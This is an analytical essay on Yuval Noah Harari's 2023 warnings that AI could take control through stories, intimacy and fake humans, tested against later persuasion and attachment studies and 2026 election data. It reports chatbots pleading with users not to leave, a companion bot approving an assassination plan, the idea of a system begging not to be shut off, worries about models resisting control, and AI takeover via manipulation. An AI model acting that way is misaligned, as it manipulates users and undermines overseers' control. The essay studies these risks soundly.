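# Yuval Noah Harari on the Lex Fridman Podcast (2023): AI, Stories and Democracy

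## The 2023 interview and the argument it makes

Yuval Noah Harari is a historian at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who wrote *Sapiens*, a bestselling history of the human species. He argues that artificial intelligence could take control of human life without violence, by producing the stories people live by and by posing as human in their conversations. In episode 390 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released on 17 July 2023, he made this case to Fridman, an AI researcher who hosts long interviews.

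The episode lasts nearly three hours and is mostly about subjects other than AI, such as Hitler, Israeli politics, the war in Ukraine, conspiracy theories, meditation, love and death. According to the timings in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yuval Noah Harari*, AI comes up mainly from 0:06 to 0:39, with a long detour into human prehistory, and from 1:59 to 2:12. Harari did not lay the argument out in order in either stretch, and one of its steps appears properly only in two essays he had published that spring. He wrote the first, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (2023), with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, the founders of the Center for Humane Technology, and it ran in The New York Times on 24 March. The second, *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system* (2023), appeared in The Economist on 28 April under his name alone.

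### Intelligence without consciousness

Harari began by distinguishing intelligence from consciousness, a distinction he thinks the technology industry tends to miss. He defined intelligence as the ability to solve problems and attain goals, such as winning at chess, driving a car or diagnosing a disease, a definition broad enough that he counted plants as intelligent too. Consciousness is the ability to feel things like pain, pleasure, love and hate. Humans and other animals solve problems by having feelings, so people easily confuse the two. But a computer program can win at chess without, as far as anyone knows, feeling happy about it. Harari left open whether anything without organic biochemistry could ever become conscious.

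He also proposed that AI should stand for "alien intelligence", meaning that it solves problems in ways unlike a human's, not that it comes from outer space ("it came from Silicon Valley").

The distinction matters because his warning does not require a machine that feels or hates. He called the picture of robots shooting people in the streets simplistic and said he worried more about AI accumulating power until people no longer understand what is happening to them. Harari himself believed in 2023 that language models have no inner life, so pointing this out does not refute his warning.

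### The theory of shared stories

Harari argues that *Homo sapiens* became powerful through its ability to cooperate flexibly in very large numbers, rather than through individual ability. He told Fridman that if he were alone on an island with a chimpanzee, an elephant and a pig, he would not bet on himself as the best survivor. Neanderthals had bigger brains than modern humans. Chimpanzees manage groups of perhaps 50 or 100, and the archaeological evidence suggests much the same for Neanderthals. About 70,000 years ago, *Homo sapiens* began to form networks without that limit, and the global trade network now includes 8 billion people.

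Harari argues that fiction lets millions of strangers cooperate. His easiest example is religion. Nobody could get chimpanzees to build a cathedral or fight a war by promising them bananas in chimpanzee heaven, but humans often do such things for similar promises. His most ambitious example is money. Nobody can eat or drink a dollar, and most dollars are not even paper. Bankers and finance ministers tell people that a dollar is worth a banana, and "as long as everybody believes it, it works." He calls money the most successful story ever told, since people who disagree about God still agree about dollars. He also considers Bitcoin a story built around some mathematics, and says it would be worthless if only its inventor believed it.

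Harari uses "fiction" to mean something people invented, not a lie. Everyone knows that the rules of football are invented, so people can change them. He reads the United States Constitution the same way, since it opens with "We the People" and includes a procedure for amending it, which Americans later used to abolish slavery. The Ten Commandments are attributed to God and have no such procedure. He also does not treat stories as the deepest reality. His test for whether the hero of a story is real is whether it can suffer. When a nation loses a war, its soldiers, civilians and horses suffer, but the nation itself does not.

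### The argument in steps

Put together from the episode and the two essays, the argument runs as follows.

1. Cooperation among large numbers of strangers rests on shared stories. Harari argued this at length in the episode.
2. Stories consist of language. This premise comes from the essays; the episode only brushes against it.
3. AI now produces language, and with it new stories and ideas. Both the episode and the essays contain this.
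4. AI can therefore act on what people believe and on whom they trust. Both contain this too.
5. Democracy is a conversation, and it needs people to trust the conversation. The trust comes from the episode. The New York Times essay has a linguistic version, in which democracy depends on conversation and conversation on language.
6. Control can therefore pass from humans to AI without force. The essay puts it most sharply ("without shooting anyone"), and in the episode Harari described a gradual loss of power that leaves people "helpless and clueless".

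The essays depend heavily on the second premise. In the first essay, Harari and colleagues derived myth, law, gods, money, nations and computer code from language. In the second, Harari argued that human rights are not in anyone's DNA and that gods are not physical realities; people made both by telling stories and writing texts. With Fridman, he only agreed that a beautiful story can persuade without being true, which he called the secret of politics and religion. A few minutes later he said that the best human qualities, such as compassion and introspection, are non-verbal. This is in slight tension with the idea that whoever masters language holds the key to everything, though Harari could answer that power and goodness are different things. He has kept to the premise since. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, according to The Christian Post's *Historian warns AI will take over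 religion, law* (2026), he predicted that AI would take over anything made of words, including Christianity and Judaism.

The third premise was news in 2023 and is commonplace now. The problem is the move from the third step to the fourth, because being able to produce a text doesn't mean people will believe it. Asked how ideas take hold, Harari himself said that no law determines which story people will believe. The Roman Empire of the third century was full of competing sects, and he guessed that if history could be replayed a hundred times, Christianity would win perhaps twice. If nobody can explain even afterwards why a story won, it is not obvious that a machine could pick winners in advance. Harari connects the two steps through personal attention, arguing that AI systems never sleep and can hold millions of conversations at once, learn about each listener and fit their words to that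 listener's life. The theory of shared stories doesn't settle whether he is right, but experiments can test the claim.

Harari also gives an argument for the conclusion that does not depend on stories. He said everyone should know that AI is the first tool that can make decisions by itself and the first that can create new ideas by itself. An atom bomb cannot choose a city to destroy, and a printing press cannot write a book. AI systems already help decide who gets a loan, a mortgage or a job. Systems that make decisions and act on them are usually called agents. "First" is too strong if a landmine or a thermostat counts as deciding, and Harari's point works better for systems whose makers could not have listed their possible choices beforehand. But a bank that lets a model refuse mortgages has given it some power, whatever anyone believes about gods or nations, so someone who rejects the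 first two premises could still accept the conclusion.

When Fridman pressed the hopeful side, Harari agreed that AI could improve medicine and education. He said he wanted companies to be careful about how they release AI into public life, not a ban on its development. Some people point out that societies survived the printing press and the radio, but Harari replied that they survived after a learning period full of failed experiments. He counted European imperialism, communism and Nazism as experiments in how to build an industrial society, and said a comparable round with AI could again kill hundreds of millions of people. His history is imprecise, since Spain and Portugal had overseas empires long before the steam engine. It is harder to dismiss his further point that the people for whom things did not turn out well are no longer around to say so.

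### Two meanings of "operating system"

Harari's best-known metaphor for all this is that AI has hacked the human operating system. He has used it for two different things.

In the essays, a culture's operating system is its language, and AI hacks it by learning to generate words, sounds and images well enough to write the myths and laws that people share. In the episode, Harari uses the phrase about 33 minutes in, on another subject. Fridman had said that he programmed some Roombas, small robot vacuum cleaners, to scream when he kicked them or they hit a wall, and that he found the illusion of suffering as powerful as the real thing. He added that it would be easy to make a system beg its owner not to switch it off. Harari answered that this "basically hacks our operating system" because it turns compassion, one of the best human qualities, against the people who have it.

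The hack in the essays works on a society's shared beliefs, while the one in the episode works on an individual's feelings. A screaming vacuum cleaner can affect an owner who minds the sound of pain, even though it has no mastery of language and no theory of money or nations. Evidence for one kind of hack is not automatically evidence for the other, since people might grow fond of chatbots but remain unmoved by machine-written ideologies, or the reverse. Harari tends to treat the two as the same, and in the episode he went straight from feigned suffering to a call to ban AI systems that pass as human.

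### Four versions of the case

Harari returned to the subject in his book *Nexus*, published in September 2024. According to Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, he argued that democracy is threatened both by digital totalitarianism and by digital anarchy, meaning deliberate chaos in public debate and social order. He also cited a study in which people recognized disinformation written by humans but believed disinformation written by AI. This is at least the right kind of evidence for the fourth step.

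| Text | Date | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times essay, with Harris and Raskin | 24 March 2023 | Language as the operating system of culture; social media as a first contact with AI that humanity lost; a survey on extinction risk |
| Economist essay | 28 April 2023 | Human rights, gods and money as products of language; cults whose scriptures a machine wrote |
| Lex Fridman Podcast, episode 390 | 17 July 2023 | The theory of stories in full; AI as a maker of decisions; feigned suffering; trust between citizens |
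| *Nexus* | September 2024 | Digital anarchy as a second danger to democracy; a study of AI-written disinformation |

### The survey figure

Harari and colleagues opened their New York Times essay by asking readers whether they would board an aeroplane if half the engineers who built it put the chance of a crash at 10 percent. They wrote that a 2022 survey had questioned "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", and that half of those surveyed saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from future AI.

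The source is AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences, and received 738 responses, a rate of 17%. "Over 700" is therefore the number of people who responded to the survey, but most of them never saw the question behind the claim, because the researchers put different questions to different random subsets.

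*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the number of responses and the median for each question. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause extinction or similar disempowerment, and the median of 149 answers was 5%. Another asked for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause such an outcome, and the median of 162 answers was 10%. Only the second result fits the essay, although the essay's wording is closer to the first question. The second question is also narrower, so its median should have been lower. AI Impacts suggested that the difference may be due to chance differences between the groups, or to people's tendency to find a detailed scenario more likely than a vague one.

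The figure still has some value. Grace explained in *FAQ* that the small groups came from random assignment, not from people skipping the question. With 162 randomly chosen respondents, the sampling error on a figure of one half is about eight percentage points either way. A broader question, which 559 people answered, covered "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, with extinction as the example. Of those people, 48% gave at least a 10% chance, and a quarter gave zero. When the researchers repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 participants, the share giving at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the wording. "Nearly half" would have been a fair summary, and "authors at two machine learning conferences" would have been a fairer description of the respondents. The survey does not support Harari's particular mechanism, though, because none of these questions mentioned stories, language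 or trust.

### Does cooperation rest on stories?

The first premise has drawn criticism since *Sapiens*. The reviewer for The New Atlantis found it a "curious" claim that humans advanced only once they started making things up. He or she contrasted Harari with Jared Diamond, whose *Guns, Germs, and Steel* explains history through climate, disease and technology, and complained that Harari wants biology to explain human behaviour but also wants ideas to drive it. In *Harari* (2023), the philosopher Gernot Böhme instead criticised Harari's storytelling, treating the books as a modern myth of humanity's transcendence and demise through technology that leaves readers fixated on doom or redemption. Harari partly conceded this when he told Fridman that he writes stories about the danger of stories.

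The objection that seems most serious for the AI argument concerns force and material interest, and neither critic presses it. The sociologist Max Weber defined the state in 1919 by its monopoly of legitimate physical force. A government can demand taxes in its own currency and jail people who refuse to pay, which gives the currency a use even among people who think little of the government. Money is also a convention that works among people who recognize it as one, because they expect others to accept it. Harari regards the dollar as a figment of the imagination, but he can still buy a banana with one because the grocer expects the wholesaler to take it.

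Harari gave two replies in the episode, neither aimed at exactly this point. At minute 43, he said that Marxists treat stories as a smokescreen for material interests, when stories create most of the interests. All humans need food and water, but few conflicts are about those. Israelis and Palestinians fight over Jerusalem, which has no oil under it, and only stories make them Israelis and Palestinians. At 1:33, he turned to academics who see nothing in history but power. If they were right, he said, talking would be pointless, since only fighting changes a balance of power. But stories, he said, can sometimes change through talk. The French and the Germans now live in peace with less territory than they once had because they found a European story that both could accept, and feminism transformed an ancient system of oppression without starting a war.

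The first reply is a good explanation of why people fight, but it explains much less about what keeps them obedient afterwards. The second shows that talk sometimes works, but the Franco-German case is weak evidence for this because, as Harari had said earlier in the conversation, Germany prospered after losing a world war to enemies who then supported it. Harari also gave Fridman a counterexample. He said surveillance technology has made it much easier for Israel to control 2.5 million Palestinians in the West Bank "against their will", with fewer soldiers. Their obedience does not come from sharing a story with the state that controls them.

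One answer, a version of which Harari gave in *Sapiens*, is that coercion takes soldiers, and at least some of them have to believe in something. Weber's word "legitimate" also suggests that coercion depends on belief. But AI weakens this answer, because if surveillance systems and autonomous weapons do more of the coercing, fewer people need to believe anything.

The premise holds in a more modest form, with shared beliefs as one support of large-scale cooperation alongside force and interest. This is enough to make influence over beliefs dangerous, but influence is still not control. An AI system that wrote every popular story in a country would command the police and the tax office only if the people who run them did as it directed. Harari and colleagues saw this, and wrote that if the takeover needed any shooting, AI could get humans to do it "just by telling us the right story". The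 argument therefore depends on how far people will trust and obey a machine that talks to them.

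## Machines that win affection and trust

Harari's first warning is about chatbots that people grow fond of. He told Fridman that companies had spent ten years building social media to grab human attention and were now building machines to grab human intimacy. He thought these new machines were much more dangerous, and called machines with a superhuman talent for relationships "psychological and social weapons of mass destruction".

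### From attention to intimacy

Harari argued that people often listen badly because their own emotions get in the way. They are waiting to speak, or are too irritated to notice what the other person feels. A computer has no emotions, so it can give the user its full attention, which Harari thinks people want almost more than anything else. Fridman objected that people only respect a listener who has moods and might walk away. Harari answered that if psychologists found that 17% inattention was ideal, engineers could program exactly that, or the system could find the best figure by trial and error.

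Nobody can prove that any other being is conscious, Harari said, so people rely on social convention, which depends on their relationships with those beings. Dog owners firmly believe that their dogs are conscious but buy bacon without hesitation, although pigs are more intelligent than dogs. People who feel heard by a chatbot and form a close relationship with it will therefore feel "almost compelled" to treat it as conscious. He expected the legal system to do the same before long, even though he doubted that the machines felt anything.

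In *What Happens When the Bots Compete for Your Love?* (2024), a New York Times essay that draws on *Nexus*, Harari explained how chatbots could use intimacy for political influence. Older algorithms could promote posts that stirred greed, hate or fear, but they had little ability to write such posts or hold a conversation, whereas chatbots can do both. He wrote that an intimate friend can sway a person's opinions in a way that mass media cannot, and that chatbots could mass-produce such friendships to win votes, sell products or spread beliefs.

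Harari gave two examples. In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA, a chatbot he was working on, was conscious and feared being turned off. When Google's executives dismissed the idea, he went public, and Google fired him. On Christmas Day 2021, 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged 5,280 messages with Sarai, a chatbot girlfriend on the app Replika. When he told it about his plan, it answered, "That's very wise."

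Neither case shows a chatbot changing anyone's politics. Lemoine formed a belief about the chatbot itself. Chail, as Harari concedes, thought of the assassination himself and apparently had mental difficulties before he met Sarai, the chatbot that approved his plan. For isolated people, such approval may be a more serious danger than persuasion, but persuasion experiments are not designed to detect it, since they measure whether people move towards a position the researchers chose.

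Fridman was more hopeful. He imagined an assistant like "a really nice friend who's an encyclopedia", which sets out the competing theories on a controversial question in calm language, though he admitted that people could later bias such a system. Harari agreed about the promise and said it was part of the danger, because it drives companies to develop AI faster and faster. In this reply, he didn't say whether the assistant itself would be safe.

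### A month with a warm chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested whether people become attached to a chatbot by having 2,028 UK adults talk to one for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They set the chatbot's warmth by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, in the model's internal activity. The warm versions joked, simulated emotion and claimed to have had experiences of their own, while the cold ones were formal. Some participants discussed personal matters and others discussed UK policy.

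On scales from 0 to 100, people with a warm version were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended than people with a cold one, and felt about 10 points better understood. But they tired of the warm versions, whose lead in how engaging people found them fell from 11 points at the start to 4 by the twentieth session. Using them for a month brought no discernible gain in emotional or social health.

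Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they interpret as a sign of dependency. This figure doesn't measure the effect of warmth, because it covers everyone in the trial, including people who talked to a cold version. The effect of warmth was smaller, about one additional case for every 23 people who had a warm version instead of a cold one. When warmth was combined with personal conversation, it was one for every 11.

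The results fit the exchange about inattention surprisingly well. Attachment was highest with a moderately warm chatbot and fell when the chatbot was extremely warm. Fridman was therefore right that people don't want a perfectly devoted companion, and Harari was right that engineers could look for the best setting. The typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to it. A month with a warm version also raised belief that AI is conscious by about 5 points, while a single conversation did not. Most participants still thought that AI was not conscious, so "almost compelled" is too strong, but beliefs moved in the direction Harari predicted.

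### From attachment to changed opinions

Whether chatbots can change minds is a separate question, and evidence on it has grown quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites Harari's Economist essay among the warnings that such systems could be disruptive. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

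AI systems moved people by about 13 points compared with the control group. Randomly recruited members of the public moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics and had three weeks' notice. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI system increased the average gift by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased it by 7 pence.

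The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from the amount of information they gave. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, the number fell to about 12, and their lead over debaters who had trained against them disappeared. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up. Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

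This is awkward for Harari, whose theory centres on stories and intimacy, but it doesn't refute him. The researchers told the AI systems to argue with information and never tested one that worked through affection. Every conversation was also between strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that existing relationships can make a message unusually effective. The result is awkward for Fridman too, because his friendly encyclopedia closely resembles the most effective persuader. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies AI's social effects at Oxford, distinguishes persuasion from manipulation. He says manipulation deceives people, while persuasion gives them reasons they can inspect, though nobody can inspect 37 claims in 14 minutes.

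In his 2024 essay, Harari adds that people who argue with a bot reveal things about themselves that help it hone its arguments. So far this looks like a minor factor. *Tailored to you* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment by Hackenburg and others, in which fitting arguments to a person's demographics or initial views had a small effect compared with changing the model, its training or its rhetorical strategy. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a memory of earlier conversations did little to increase attachment.

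People paid to take part in a debate are also an unusual audience. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied conditions closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. The first group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second had an unmodified chatbot. The third had the unmodified chatbot and then a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

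Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about eleven times as much. These shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

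Harari could reply that force is unnecessary if people are fond of the chatbot. Someone who talks to a companion every evening might happily sit through the conversation that moves opinion by 21 points. Attachment would then matter by keeping people listening, even if it added nothing to the arguments. None of these experiments tests that, because Kirk and colleagues measured attachment but not political persuasion, while Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion without a prior relationship. A trial that gave people a warm chatbot for a month and then had it argue for a policy would test Harari's claim much more directly.

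### What the effects could add up to

The size of the political danger depends on how many people a chatbot reaches as well as how far it moves them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, make the same point by separating whether people receive a message from whether they accept it. In its simplest form:

shift in public opinion = share of voters reached × effect on each group reached

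If chatbots reached 10% of voters, covert argument would move opinion in the whole electorate by 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 points, while one open conversation with each of those voters would move it by 0.1 × 21 = 2.1 points. In a two-way vote, a shift of 2.1 points changes the margin by 4.2 points, which would decide many close elections.

Using the same 10% for both favors open persuasion, because most voters would have to agree to take part. A company that tampered with a popular chatbot could covertly reach far more people. But even if it reached every voter, it would move opinion by 1 point, about as much as open conversations with one voter in twenty.

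The calculation also leaves out fading. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants after five to ten months, they found that an AI effect of 12.9 points had fallen to 1.9. If the effect of the open conversations faded at the same rate, the 2.1 points would shrink to about 0.3. In an earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after one month, which would leave about 0.8 points. A campaign that reached people in the final week would lose less, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

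*Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (CBS News, 2026) reports that campaigns experimented with AI texting during the 2026 US midterms, mainly to hear from more voters but sometimes to persuade them. If both sides use AI to persuade voters, much of the effect should cancel out. It would not cancel out if the maker of a widely used model decided which positions the model argues for, a possibility that Hackenburg and colleagues raise.

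Finally, changing people's opinions does not necessarily change how they vote. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects of AI conversations on political behaviour, but the conversations that changed attitudes most were not reliably the ones that changed behaviour. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli argues that if superhuman persuasion worked outside experiments, its effects should be visible by now, and that there is no evidence of them. This is a fair challenge to reading 21 points as a forecast. It is a weaker argument against covert influence, since an ordinary poll would not detect a shift of 0.1 points.

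### AI that seems conscious

Attachment also raises the question of what people owe a machine that appears to have feelings. Harari's proposed ban on feigned suffering would apply only when a company assumes its AI has no consciousness and builds it to manipulate people by exploiting their compassion. Such designs take little skill. In an experiment with 1,161 people, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) used a chatbot modelled on popular companion apps, which answered some participants' goodbyes with lines such as "Please don't leave, I need you!" If signs of consciousness emerged spontaneously, however, Harari would want people to interpret them with great care. He told Fridman that a machine that can suffer needs protection and rights.

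Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, rejects that possibility for today's systems. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), he writes that AIs do not feel or suffer, and calls them "internally hollow". He criticizes Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic trains Claude partly on a document it calls a constitution, in which the company says it is unsure whether Claude is a moral patient (a being whose interests count morally) and considers the issue "live enough to warrant caution". Suleyman objects that this teaches Claude that it may be conscious and may deserve rights, and that humans may be unable to control a system that believes this. He has said that Microsoft would not adopt comparable measures, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026).

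Suleyman's worry about control could be justified even if he is wrong about consciousness, because a system that acts as though it has rights might resist its owners whether or not it feels anything. The worry therefore deserves an answer even from people who share Anthropic's uncertainty. But the difficulty of controlling a machine is not evidence that it cannot suffer. If Harari is right that nobody can prove consciousness in any being except themselves, nobody knows enough to deny it in machines as flatly as Suleyman does. The chatbots' own statements don't help much, because companies can train a model to say it may have feelings or to deny having any.

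Harari's ban would probably not apply to Anthropic, which does not assume that Claude lacks consciousness and presents its policy as caution. It might not cover an ordinary friendly chatbot either, because its makers can say they only wanted it to be pleasant. Yet in Kirk and colleagues' trial, moderate warmth was enough to make people sadder at parting and more inclined to believe that AI is conscious. A third of the participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, and most of them had used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT rather than companion apps.

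## Fake humans and democratic debate

Harari's second warning is about AI systems that people mistake for humans. He told Fridman that democracy is a conversation between people, and that millions or billions of AI agents posing as human would ruin it. Citizens would stop trusting one another, he said, and a country could then have other types of regime, "but not democracy".

### Democracy as a conversation

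Harari puts this claim in historical context in his New York Times essay of September 2024. Premodern democracies existed only in city-states such as Athens and Rome or in smaller tribes, because no technology allowed millions of people to hold a conversation. Newspapers, the telegraph and the radio made large democracies possible, so he expects any major change in information technology to cause political upheaval. In *Humankind's Comparative Advantage*, an interview for the IMF's magazine, he told Edwards (2024) that trust depends on communication.

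Fake humans could do harm in two ways. First, a person who argues with a propaganda bot wastes their time, because the bot isn't open to persuasion. Second, once people know that any stranger online may be a bot, they have less reason to listen to real strangers. Trust could fail even if bots changed no votes, so evidence about whether bots persuade people can't settle whether Harari is right.

Harari has become less sure that dictatorships would cope with AI. A few days before the episode came out, *‘Sapiens’ author Yuval Noah Harari warns that A.I. could erode trust* (Vanham and Gordon, 2023) quoted him as saying that they might "manage somehow". After *Nexus* appeared, he told Gardels, in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, that AI might favour dictatorships because it can process the mass of information that overwhelmed Soviet planners. But he also said that it would make mistakes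 nobody could correct, and that an AI that learned to manipulate a paranoid ruler would control the whole country.

### A ban modelled on counterfeit money

Harari argued that "the same way we ban fake money, we should ban fake humans." The ban would cover invented people as well as copies of real ones. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he gave the example of a post shared by 500 accounts. Readers learn something about public opinion if 500 people shared it, but he doesn't care what 500 bots shared. He would still allow AI doctors and teachers, as long as everyone knew they were AI. Vanham and Gordon report that he also proposed prison sentences of up to 20 years for developers who create bots and let them operate unchecked.

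Fridman objected that the distinction between humans and AI might become less clear. People may love an AI system, and the system may come to identify as human, so removing its voice from social media could start to seem wrong. Harari answered that AI systems can have a voice as long as they identify themselves as AI.

He also argued that the ban would not restrict free speech, since bots have no freedom of expression. That argument is incomplete, because a bot usually has an owner with political opinions, and in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) the US Supreme Court protected people who distribute anonymous political leaflets. Harari could reply that the owner may publish any opinion but may not pretend that 500 people share it. That is a good reply, because the number of speakers is a matter of fact.

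Enforcement would burden real people, though. A shopkeeper can check a banknote for the features that a central bank designed, but no equivalent authority certifies that someone is human. To keep fake humans out, a platform would have to make its users prove that they are people, and a dissident or a whistleblower would have to trust whoever did the checking. Cryptographers have designed ways to prove that an account belongs to a person without revealing which one, but that person could still rent the account to someone running a bot.

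### How democracies correct their mistakes

About an hour into the episode, Harari argued that liberal democracy differs from fascism and communism because it assumes that everyone is fallible, including those who check others, and so needs many checks. The Nazis considered Hitler infallible and the Soviet Communists thought the same of their party, he said, and an infallible leader or party doesn't need courts or newspapers to check it. Harari gave Israel as an example of a country with too few checks, since one majority controls both parliament and government and only the Supreme Court can stop it.

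*Nexus* turns this into a general theory. Harari describes a dictatorship as a network that sends all information to one centre, and a democracy as a network in which companies, associations and individuals decide many things without asking the centre. Democracies also have strong self-correcting mechanisms, which are institutions that find and repair a society's errors. Elections are one, but he told Gardels that they aren't enough, since a ruler who controls the courts and the media can hold an election every four years and win 90% of the vote. Australian Book Review cites his example of science, which corrects itself through replication and peer review. The amendment procedure he praised to Fridman is another example. According to Kirkus Reviews, he thinks anyone who hopes to build an infallible AI can draw a lesson from holy books that believers consider infallible.

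Courts and legislatures depend on conversation because they can correct an error only after someone has noticed it and persuaded others that it matters. At 1:29 in the episode, Harari asked where such persuasion still happens. The American founders created Congress for it, but he doubted that any speech there now changes anyone's mind on the other side. If nowhere else has taken over that role, he said, American democracy is dying. He asked the same question about China's Politburo, where he did not know whether anyone would dare to disagree with Xi Jinping.

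Harari exaggerates about Congress, since the parties still negotiate and some bills pass with votes from both. His remark is also a problem for the warning about bots, because the members of Congress are human. If they have stopped listening to each other, fake humans are not the reason, and banning fake humans wouldn't make them listen again. Harari didn't mention to Fridman that the theory of self-correction also gives some grounds for hope, because if democracies are good at repairing their errors, they may repair this one too.

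### The predictions for 2024 and 2028

In the Economist essay, as Econlib quotes it, Harari told readers to think of the 2024 presidential race and imagine AI tools that mass-produce political content, fake news and scriptures for new cults. He was describing a scenario more than making a forecast, but the expectation was common. According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), 2024 was supposed to be the "first AI election".

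Some deception of this kind occurred. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. But AI accounted for a small share of the election misinformation counted that year. The News Literacy Project, an American education group, catalogued nearly 1,000 pieces of misinformation about the 2024 election and found that about 6% involved generative AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found no intent to deceive in half of its cases, and argued that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

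All three counts include only known fakes, so they miss any fake human who fools everyone. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) identified 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. They found them because some had accidentally posted the chatbot's refusals to answer, which a more careful operator would have filtered out.

AI-made advertising had grown enormously by the 2026 midterms. The Wesleyan Media Project published a first count in May, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), and updated it in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives the project's October figures and its estimate of only $50,000 for the whole 2024 cycle. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads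 in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives a post-election total and attributes 90% of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups.

| Date of report (2026) | AI-made ads found so far | Spending so far | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | at least $19.7 million | Wesleyan Media Project |
| September | at least 164 | just under $80 million | Wesleyan Media Project |
| October | 220 | over $137 million | Xinhua |
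| November | not given | $187 million | Deck |

The Wesleyan researchers looked for AI disclaimers, news reports and visible signs of AI, and call their figures an undercount. The spending doesn't seem to have had much effect. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Republicans suffered heavy losses, and that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas. This is weak evidence that the ads had no effect, since nobody knows how Talarico would have done without them. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns are still learning how to use AI.

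These ads are also a poor test of Harari's warning. A campaign ad with a fabricated picture is deceptive, but viewers know it comes from a campaign. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a case much closer to what Harari feared. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write articles in their names. The operatives tried to place almost 100 of these articles in small and medium-sized outlets around the world, and legitimate outlets published some of them.

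The spending figures also don't show whether people trust each other less. Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts fear voters will doubt real material as well as believe fakes. Bode and Groome (2026) report in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that election officials have a similar worry about trust in the voting process, but these concerns are not measurements of trust.

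In the other dated prediction, Harari and colleagues wrote in March 2023 that by 2028 the presidential race "might no longer be run by humans". They didn't define "run", and 2028 is still two years away. AI now produces a visible share of campaign material, and consultants have begun to tailor campaigns to AI. Xinhua describes a platform from the left-wing group Run for Something that tracks language models' output about candidates and recommends ways to change it. It also quotes a conservative strategist as saying, "We're campaigning for the AI vote now." But people still choose the candidates, the message and the budget. For the prediction to come true, they would have to hand those decisions to AI, and there was little sign of this in the midterms.

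### Is attention the real limit?

In response to Pierre Lemieux's Econlib post about the Economist essay, a reader called MarkW objected that millions of people already produce political content for free every day, and that "Attention is scarce, not text." Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) similarly argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that people who want false stories can already find plenty of them, and that most other people give such stories little attention.

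Lemieux replied that numbers matter, because a claim seems more credible when 100 million bots repeat it. Another reader, Dylan, pointed to text-message scams in which the scammer chats with a victim for weeks before asking for money. These take a lot of human labour, but a chatbot could run them cheaply and remember everything the victim had said. MarkW still disagreed. Dylan had said that Tony Blair once nearly won him over on the Iraq war, and MarkW answered that Blair was a famous man whom Dylan knew by reputation. He asked how an invented person would get anyone to listen.

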